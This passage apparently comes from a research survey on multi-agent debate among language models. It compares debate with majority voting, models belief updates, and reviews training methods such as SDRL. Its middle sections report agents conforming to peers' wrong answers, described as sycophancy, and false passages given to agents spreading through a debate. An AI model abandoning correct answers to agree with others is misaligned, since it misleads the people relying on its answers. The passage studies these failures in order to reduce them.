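A vote also requires answers that can match. Two agents will rarely write the same summary, proof or program, so there may be nothing to count. Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents debate summaries of 30 news articles. The best agent's score for word overlap with a reference summary was 27.6 before debate and 28.3 after three rounds. Debate made little difference there either, but a developer can't simply replace it with a majority vote.

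### Why debate may leave average accuracy unchanged

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. If the counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, the agent is right with probability 3/5. For each answer the agent reads from another agent, it adds one to that answer's count.

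Let S be the agent's total count, p its belief in the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and c the number of those that are right. Its new belief is:

(p·S + c) / (S + n)

If every agent is right with probability p, then c averages n·p, and the expected new belief is (p·S + n·p) / (S + n), which equals p.

If the agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, then on average it reads three right answers and two wrong ones. That makes its counts (6, 4) and leaves its belief at 0.6. In any one debate the belief can rise as high as 0.8, if all five answers are right, or fall as low as 0.3, if they are all wrong, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since each bet can win or lose but the expected amount doesn't change.

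Voting increases expected accuracy when each agent is more likely to choose the right answer than any other single answer. If five independent agents choose between two answers and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 agents, this rises to 85%. If there are several wrong answers, the right one can win without a majority. Voting lowers expected accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely choice. If five agents choose between two answers and each has a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

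In the model, debate can also weaken a vote even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. After one round, the five agents in the example have all read the same answers and share the same new belief, so unusually bad first answers lower every agent's chance of being right. Averaged over every possible set of first answers, a vote after the round is right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before it.

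### How well the model fits

The martingale result requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail in sparse debates, where not every agent reads all the others, because agents that read different answers end up with different beliefs. In a line of three identical agents, for example, the middle one reads more answers than the two at the ends. Choi and colleagues tested sparse debates on formal logic and found that average accuracy still changed little from one round to the next.

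In a mixed team, the model predicts that weaker agents will gain from reading stronger ones, and stronger agents will lose from reading weaker ones. The group's combined belief still doesn't change, as long as everyone reads everyone and all the agents start with the same total count. An agent with a higher total is harder to sway, so a group could improve on average if its best agents also had the highest totals.

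Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over five rounds as essentially flat, which is fair for only some of the benchmarks. Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and the last round, but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

These figures may also leave out the most important change, because they start at round 1, and the paper's notation puts the independent answers in round 0. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debating agents averaged 54.0% in round 1. If the two figures are comparable, accuracy fell by 27 points in the first exchange, whereas in a fair game it would stay the same on average. This drop would explain why debate did so badly on arithmetic, but the fair-game model doesn't explain why reading peers' answers should do that much damage.

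The model suggests that a debate would improve if right answers were more likely to survive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. A working system can't do this because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance. It also inflates the debate's score, because an agent that guesses correctly between two options keeps that answer. The result is best read as an upper limit on what protecting right answers could achieve in this setup.

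Two other rules use the group's majority in place of the correct answer. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, but the vote without debate was still slightly better.

### Adding critique to the model

In the counting model, an agent that reads a careful solution and an agent that reads a wild guess update in exactly the same way, as long as the two give the same answer. Liu and colleagues add a term for what the agent learns by examining the responses, which they call private critique. The agent now updates its counts like this:

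new counts = old counts + critique + w × (counts of the answers it read)

The weight w is how much the agent cares about its peers' answers. Let m be the total amount of critique, and let δ be the amount that goes to the right answer minus m·p, which is what the right answer would get if the critique only repeated the agent's current belief. Under the same condition as before, that peers hold the agent's belief on average, the expected change in belief is:

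δ / (S + m + w·n)

If the agent from the earlier example receives one unit of critique that puts 0.8 on the right answer and 0.2 on the wrong one, with w = 1, the right answer's expected count becomes 3 + 0.8 + 3 = 6.8, out of a total of 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. The agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.618. The formula gives the same increase, because δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and 0.2/11 is about 0.018.

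The same critique would lower the belief of an agent already at 0.9, because δ would be −0.1. This matches the pattern in the first section, where a critic that helped a weak solver harmed a strong one.

Each round adds to the agent's total count, so later critiques move the agent less. If δ stays at 0.2, the first three rounds add 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 points, and ten rounds add about 7 points altogether. The table shows how one round affects a vote between two answers in the worked example.

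| Five agents choosing between two answers | Each agent right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| After one round of counting answers | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| After one round with a unit of good critique | 61.8% | 69.8% |

In this example, critique more than offsets the harm that one round does to the vote, but the net gain is only 1.5 points. If the critique were somewhat weaker, the group would do worse than if it had voted immediately.

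### When five agents count as fewer

The damage comes from the agents' answers becoming correlated. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective group size:

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

Here N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. With five agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more agents hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective size always stays below 2. In the worked example, one round of counting raises ρ from 0 to 0.05 and reduces the effective size from 5 to about 4.2.

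The effective size is part of an upper limit on how often the vote is wrong, so it doesn't mean that five such agents vote exactly as well as 1.7 independent ones. For groups this small, the limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the upper limit on the error rate is 1,000%. The formula is more useful for showing that correlation can cancel most of the benefit of a larger group.

This correlation is different from the shared errors described in the section on choosing a critic. Independent attempts by copies of one model have ρ = 0 on any given question, even if the model tends to get that question wrong. In that case, the copies will often agree on the wrong answer because it is the one each is most likely to give. The correlation in the formula appears when the agents read the same messages and a chance event in one response affects them all.

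The results Liu and colleagues got with Qwen3-4B fit this account. They counted how many of the agents' answers changed from wrong to right in one round, and how many changed from right to wrong. The table compares the net change with the change in the vote, both in percentage points.

| Problems | Agents' own accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| AMC 2023 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
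| AIME 2025 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

On each set, the vote did about two points worse than the agents individually. When an agent switches to the right answer, the agents' average rises, but the vote doesn't change if most of the group already had that answer. Measuring only individual accuracy would therefore overstate the benefit of debate. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the numbers are rough.

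### Whether the gains come from critique

The theorem assumes that critique has an advantage but doesn't predict when it will have one. Nobody can observe the critique term directly, and almost any change in accuracy would fit some value of δ. Liu and colleagues looked for separate evidence by asking a language model to grade the agents' critiques. Critiques from Qwen3-4B without debate training averaged 1.37 out of 3 for correctness on MATH500 and 0.46 on AIME 2024.

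Yet the agents became less accurate on MATH500, where their critiques were better, and more accurate on AIME 2024, where their critiques were mostly wrong. The difference in difficulty probably explains this, since there are many right answers to spoil on MATH500 and few on AIME. But the result also suggests that the agents improved on AIME in some way other than finding one another's mistakes, for example by recognizing better solutions. The theorem's critique term includes anything that makes an agent favor the right answer more than its peers' answers alone would.

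Telling agents to examine the reasoning more carefully didn't help this model. With prompts that asked for reflection, the average vote fell from 46.6% before debate to 44.0% after it. With prompts that asked for verification, it fell from 44.3% to 43.6%. Both starting points were lower than the 52.8% in the main experiment. Liu and colleagues had more success when they trained models on their own conflicting solutions, which the section on training covers.

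The reasoning text can also make a debate's result worse. In one MATH500 example, five copies of Liu and colleagues' trained model had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k). The correct answer is 2k + 2, but one agent answered 2 because it gave the coefficient of k, which the problem hadn't asked for. As the debate continued, more agents switched to that answer and wrote longer explanations. Wrong responses in this case study averaged 7,121 tokens before debate, compared with 2,227 for right ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong traces dominate the text the agents read. The counting model doesn't include trace length, so it can't account for this effect.

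### Auditing the points where traces diverge

If the agents' reasoning contains useful evidence that is lost in a vote, a good reader of their reasoning traces should do better than the vote. Yang and colleagues tested this with the auditing system described in the section on choosing a critic. The system merges the traces into a tree, and an auditor chooses a branch at each fork.

The system decides which steps to merge by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists are.

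The auditor checks the arithmetic, facts, logic, problem conditions and any added assumptions, and it prefers concise reasoning. The system can keep several branches open in case an early decision was wrong. If the branches lead to different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself and sees which answer matches its own.

In one example, several agents had a sensible plan for a word problem about pizza, but most got the wrong answer. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another because it added a person called Kate to the number of people eating. It then chose the right answer, which only a minority had given. A vote could not have found these mistakes because it counts only final answers.

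The table compares the results of three ways of choosing the final answer after the same kind of debate. The judge is a language model that reads the complete traces.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Judge | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| AMC | 19.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| MATH | 54.9% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.6% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

The judge did no better than the vote on average, so access to the reasoning isn't enough by itself. The auditor was ahead on every benchmark. It also led by 2.7 to 3.4 points on average when Yang and colleagues organized the agents in three other ways.

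On GSM8K, the judge recovered only 7% of the right answers that a wrong majority had outvoted, compared with 65% for the auditor. The auditor also kept 97% of right majority answers, compared with 90% for the judge. At those rates, the auditor overturns one in every 37 right majority answers, so it corrects more answers than it spoils if there is at least one outvoted right answer for every 24 right majority answers. A model that solved the problem again from scratch recovered 35% of the outvoted right answers but kept only 77% of the right majority answers.

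Comparing branches may contribute less to this advantage than the main comparison suggests, because part of it may come from the auditor's special training to resist the majority. In the main tests of the system's parts, Yang and colleagues varied how it splits and compares steps and whether it keeps several branches open. Those tests don't show how an auditor without the special training would do, or how a judge with similar training would do on complete traces.

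The auditor read only short passages around each fork, so it used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge. Those figures cover only the choice of a final answer, not the traces the agents have to write first. A vote uses no further tokens once the traces are written.

The auditor helped less with stronger models. On GSM8K after a debate, it improved on the vote by 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 93.6%. An auditor can't help when the agents all make the same mistake or when none of them finds the right answer. It would therefore make sense to collect independent answers first, accept them when they agree, and use an auditor only when they don't. This would miss cases where every agent gives the same wrong answer, but a debate starting from those answers would have trouble with them too.

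## How agents talk each other out of correct answers

An agent in a debate can give up a right answer after reading its peers' responses. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, these losses are offset on average by agents correcting wrong answers. In experiments, however, groups of small models often end a debate with fewer right answers than they would have had by working alone. Pressure to agree is one cause, but some models also perform worse when they read too much text.

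### Ten copies of a small model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small open model answer each question. In the first round, every agent worked alone. The agents then revised their answers twice, and the most common final answer won. The agents revised under three conditions:

- In debate, each agent read the answers of its nine peers, with their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning.
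- In self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer.
- In a control condition, each agent read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

The control helps separate the effect of what the peers wrote from the effect of a longer prompt. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school word problems, and from MMLU-Hard, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

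| | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

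Debate didn't have the best score in any row. For Qwen and Ministral, it scored significantly lower than the best alternative on both sets, while Llama's differences could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the problem it was solving. Debate used between just over 2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because every agent read nine responses in each revision.

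The large gains from self-correction seem to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own answers. The first prompt, which required concise answers of at most four lines, probably explains part of this. With a longer prompt that let it work carefully and check itself, a single Qwen agent scored 43.5% on GSM-Hard instead of 25.6%. On MMLU-Hard it scored 66.7% with 619 tokens. Ten self-correcting agents needed 6,170 tokens for the same score, and the debate reached 60.7% with 17,401. But the longer prompt lowered Ministral's GSM-Hard score to 18.7%.

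Qwen scored six points lower with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard, but this gap is less certain than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests, because it comes from the same 100 questions run three times. Self-correction was ahead by 5 points in the first run, behind by 1 in the second and ahead by 14 in the third. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made the agents' word choices more random, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. The results for Ministral on GSM-Hard are much more certain, since debate trailed by at least 21 points in every run.

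### Conformity, upset reasoning and outvoted answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured three ways a debate can fail. The table shows them for the last round, along with the share of wrong answers that agents corrected.

| | Agents with the majority's answer | Right answers that turned wrong | Wrong answers that turned right | Right answer present but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7 points |
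| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3 points |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3 points |

They call the first measure modal sycophancy and define it as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the answer most of its peers gave in the previous round. Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. The 85.5% figure probably includes agents that had held the majority's answer all along, so it likely overstates how many gave in to their peers. According to captions in the paper's appendices, the measure includes every agent whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not the agent changed its answer.

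Comparing agreement with and without debate gives a better measure of debate's effect, which is real but much smaller than the headline number suggests. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of the Qwen agents gave their group's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, in which agents read nothing from one another. Across the two sets of questions, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points for Qwen and Llama.

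The second failure is that agents abandon right answers after reading their peers' responses. In the last round on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents with a right answer replaced it with a wrong one 70% of the time. In 100 cases, self-correction solved a problem that debate got wrong. Before the debate, at least one agent had been right in 96 of these cases, and most of the group had been right in 56.

The Ministral agents agreed with one another less after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%), so they weren't conforming. The longer prompt seems to have confused them. Reading about unrelated problems also made them do worse, though by less. Qwen's losses on GSM-Hard had little to do with peers, since its agents changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones in debate and 6.2% in self-correction.

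The third failure occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the group votes for a different one. In Ministral's GSM-Hard debates, at least one agent ended with the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the group was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. With self-correction, the gap was 18.7 points.

On MMLU-Hard, by contrast, self-correction left larger gaps than debate for all three models, up to 41.7 points for Llama. Ten agents with varied answers to a four-option question will often include a right one by luck, so a large gap doesn't show that anything went wrong in the discussion. The disappearance of the right answer from the whole group is a clearer sign of damage. At least one Llama agent was right on 89.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions after self-correction, but on only 69.3% after debate. An auditor like the one in the previous section would therefore have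 a right answer available more often if it read the answers before the agents debated them.

### Objections to the experiment

The agents had very little room to criticize each other. Ten Qwen agents together wrote about 2,400 tokens per GSM-Hard problem over three rounds, or around 80 tokens per response. An agent can't examine nine solutions in 80 tokens, and it saw only short extracts of its peers' reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to evaluate that reasoning carefully and a warning that it might be wrong, but no instruction to find the first wrong step or test a claim. The experiment is good evidence against swapping short answers but much weaker evidence against detailed critique.

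The models were also small, but a larger model of the same generation had the same problem in a preliminary test on 100 GSM-Hard problems. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction. Agreement after debate reached 96.5%, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds.

A newer reasoning model did somewhat better. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on, scored 86% on MMLU-Hard by voting on their first answers, 87% with self-correction, and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, the vote scored 73% and debate 72%. With only 100 questions in each set, these differences are too small to show reliably which method is better. But the agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round, so they may be harder to sway.

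None of the experiments in this section used a frontier model from 2026. The only closed model is GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and the largest open one is gpt-oss-120b. Current frontier models may defend correct answers better than these did.

### Mixed teams

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed from strongest to weakest. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and debated for two rounds. They repeated this five times. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate.

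| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
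| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered every team's score on CommonsenseQA, including three teams that were each made up of copies of one model. In many teams, accuracy kept falling as the debate went on. Many of the changes are only one or two points, about the size of the standard errors, but the losses of 7 to 12 points are too large to dismiss. Debate helped some teams, mostly on mathematics.

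Even where debate helped, only one mixed team scored higher than GPT-4o-mini alone, by 1.4 points on GSM8K. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonsenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. A developer who has one clearly better model should usually let it answer alone, or take a vote among several copies of it.

Wynn and colleagues also found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it, and less likely with each peer that agreed. Following the majority is often sensible, since on most questions the majority is more likely to be right than a lone dissenter, but an agent that does so can't help the group when the majority is wrong, which is the only time a debate can improve on a vote.

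Bertalanič and Fortuna found an exception in a small test. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after self-correction. Debates among ten copies of a single model had scored 39.3% for Llama and 20.7% for Ministral. But on MMLU-Hard, the same team scored lower after debate (48.0%) than after self-correction (54.5%). A team of Qwen and Llama agents did slightly worse with debate on both sets. Each result comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the exception needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

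### False information among well-meaning agents

Agents often work from different documents, and one of them may have read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which no agent tries to deceive the others. Three copies of a model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or gpt-oss-120b) debated questions about common sense, morality and general knowledge. One, two or all three copies received a short passage, written by a language model, that supported a wrong answer.

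The study compares each debate with a vote among three independent answers, with the same number of agents exposed to the passage. This comparison is fairer than most. When one agent is misinformed, the group usually gets the right answer, but the vote shows that the other two could have outvoted that agent without any discussion. Without the vote for comparison, the debate would look robust.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded its peers. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote for GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. Debate helped Llama-3.3-70B in fewer cases, and on the common-sense questions it was about 7 points worse than the vote.

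So debate helped when the vote was likely to fail. Discussion gives an outnumbered agent a chance to object. Even when all three agents had read the false passage, some may have resisted it at first and then influenced the others. But even after discussion, a fully misinformed group ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

Misinformed agents influenced their peers more than uninformed agents did because they disagreed more often. When they disagreed, an uninformed agent switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to an uninformed peer's. Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

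For the same reason, the last speaker shouldn't decide the result. Becker and colleagues compared a final vote with a rule that took the last speaker's answer. With one misinformed agent, the vote was 6 to 13 points better on the moral questions for every model, mainly because of debates in which that agent spoke last. When all three agents were misinformed, the last speaker's answer was about as good as the vote, or better.

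True information can spread too. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a passage supporting the right answer brought the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on the general-knowledge questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed no difference.

These debates used only passages that two other language models had confirmed to be misleading, and those were also the most effective ones, so ordinary mistakes in retrieved documents would probably do less harm. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

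### Stated confidence and varied starting answers

Voting takes less compute than debate, so a remedy for these failures has to outperform both voting and ordinary debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to debate, using five agents and five rounds.

The first change makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. The system draws ten answers and picks five, with as many different answers among them as possible. If eight of the ten answers are 12 and the other two are 15 and 18, the debate starts with 15, 18 and three copies of 12. This selection would be a poor way to prepare a vote, because it weakens a majority that is usually right. It makes sense only if the agents can tell good answers from bad ones in the discussion.

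In the second change, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, so others can give more weight to answers that are likely to be right. In the previous section's counting example, an agent with counts of 3 and 2 read three right answers and two wrong ones, and its belief in the right answer stayed at 0.6. If the wrong answers had come with less confidence and added only half a count each, the totals would have been 6 and 3, and the agent's belief would have risen to 0.67.

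This works only if agents are more confident when they are right, and untrained models are bad at judging their own confidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first rounds, 78.5% to 95.6% of the stated confidences were 100 out of 100, and stated confidence had almost no relation to correctness. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train their agents, rewarding right answers and penalizing confidence in wrong ones. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

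| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The varied start gained about one point or less over the vote, and trained confidence gained 1 to 2.5 points. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the varied start drew ten answers while the vote used five, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote among the trained agents. As a control, they also trained agents to combine answers without a reward for confidence. With a varied start, those agents averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, so the confidence reward itself seems to add one or two points.

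Confidence training also beat the vote on the two benchmarks not used in training, by 1.5 and 3.1 points for Qwen and by 6.2 and 5.0 points for Llama. This is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that the agents learned something general about when to trust one another.

### Passing on only the messages that disagree

If three agents give the same answer for similar reasons, a fourth agent learns little more from reading all three than from reading one, but is under more pressure to agree. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that filters the messages between rounds. It reads all the responses and selects, by number, those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The system then passes on those messages unchanged, along with the last vote and a score for how uncertain each agent was, calculated from the probabilities the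 model gave to its own words.

In one arithmetic example, two of three agents answered 117 and the third gave the right answer, 124. Ordinary debate failed to overturn the majority, but with the filter, the group settled on 124. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for four agents.

| | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
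| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The filter beats the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points, but these figures probably overstate its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues ran two rounds of debate and reported the better one, which a working system can't do because it doesn't have the correct answers. The vote's score also varied a lot. For the smallest model, it was 49.4% on GSM8K in this comparison and 60.4% in another, although the debate couldn't have affected it.

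It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that kept similar messages instead of conflicting ones. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3%, keeping similar messages scored 73.0%, and keeping conflicting messages scored 79.7%. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even when similar messages were kept. It may come from the vote and the uncertainty scores in the prompt, or just from giving a small model less to read.

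### Sparse links

Sparse links, which let each agent read only some of its peers, save tokens. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine on MMLU-Hard, token use fell from 17,401 to 7,854 and accuracy stayed at 60.7%. Agreement with the majority fell only from 85.5% to 77.2%, so two peers were enough to produce most of the conformity.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, ordinary debate with sparse links scored higher than a vote for two models, by 1.5 and 0.3 points, and lower for the other two, by 1.0 and 1.7 points. On average, it did no better than the vote.

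Choosing the links between agents more carefully might work better. In *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters debated, and the system updated the links in every round. To score each possible link, the system multiplies the sending model's expected ability (based on its size and amount of training data), its average confidence so far, and how much its responses have differed from the receiver's. It then divides the product by a measure of how little the sender has taken part. Each agent reads only the peers whose links to it score at least the average for that agent. To stop overconfident models from dominating, the system caps initial confidence at 0.8.

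Sun and colleagues report that this cut the text each agent had to read by up to 71% and beat earlier methods by up to 12.3 points on sets of 100 questions. The 12.3-point gain is the largest of many differences, and it doesn't isolate the improvement over a vote. For now, saving tokens is a better reason to use sparse links than improving accuracy.

### Hidden names, warnings and assigned fault-finding

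Another idea is to hide who wrote each response, so that an agent can't defer to a famous model or favor its own text, as models did in the labeling experiments described earlier. But names can't explain most of the conformity in debates. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents knew their peers only by number and still moved toward the majority. They did know which answer was their own, and hiding that too might remove a bias, but it could also make them more likely to abandon a right answer. None of the comparisons with voting described above isolates the effect of hiding names, so we don't know whether it helps.

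Telling agents to care about the truth has not worked well. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for a correct answer and should maximize it. The idea came from surveys in which people gave less partisan answers when paid to be accurate. The agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Becker and colleagues had more success with a specific warning, one sentence in the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of debates decided by vote by up to 18 points. It helped less when only one agent was misinformed, because the other two usually outvoted it anyway. When the passage was true or there was no passage, the warning made no significant difference. These gains are relative to the same debate without the warning. A simple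 vote among agents given the same warning might improve just as much.

The warning probably worked because it specified which text to doubt. A general instruction to watch for trick questions made results worse in an experiment described earlier, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's reminder that peers might be wrong didn't stop their agents from abandoning correct answers.

Becker and colleagues added a verifier agent to a debate to list unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. They attribute this to the timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions when they received the list.

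Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect a more general problem, which they didn't test: an agent that has to object will also attack sound reasoning, and its peers may then abandon that reasoning. If they are right, the critic should be allowed to report that it found no errors, and it should speak early enough for the others to check its objections.

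## Training agents to give and use critique

Telling agents to care about the truth did little to stop them from giving up correct answers. Training might do more, because most reasoning models have had no practice with other agents' work. In the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model attempts each problem alone, a program checks its final answer, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model never practices choosing between its own solution and one that contradicts it, which it has to do in every round of a debate.

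A model that can solve problems, and even correct its solutions on request, may still judge those solutions poorly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a model that could improve its proofs when a separate critic pointed out the flaws. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even where the critic easily found mistakes.

### Rewarding the agent that revises

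Liu and colleagues developed Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), in which a single model practices answering after it has read two of its own solutions. A training step works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Each one earns +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. The system discards problems on which all eight solutions earned the same reward.
3. It picks two solutions to each of the problems it will use for debate practice. One version picks them at random. The other picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order.
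4. The model reads a conversation that presents the first solution as its own and the second as another agent's. The prompt tells it to list the conflicts, criticize the wrong steps, defend its answer or switch, and write out a full solution.
5. The model writes four or eight new responses, which again earn +1 or −1 for the final answer.
6. The system updates the model on both sets of responses.

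Training scores each response against the others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1. If two of eight responses are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the right responses score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the system discards those problems.

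Liu and colleagues compared SDRL with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and school problems, for the version of SDRL that pairs the two most common answers. The debates had five agents and one round.

| Model and training | One agent | Vote of five | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
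| Qwen2.5-3B, SDRL | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, SDRL | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SDRL | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The solver improved by 1.3 to 3.6 points when working alone, but for the two larger models most of the gain came from the group debate. The 8-billion-parameter model's score after debate rose by 8 points, of which 2.5 came from better first answers and 5.5 from the debate itself.

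SDRL takes more computation per step, but that doesn't explain the result. Liu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with SDRL for 125 steps instead of 200, which took less computation than the ordinary training. Its first vote scored a point below the ordinary model's, but it reached 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary model.

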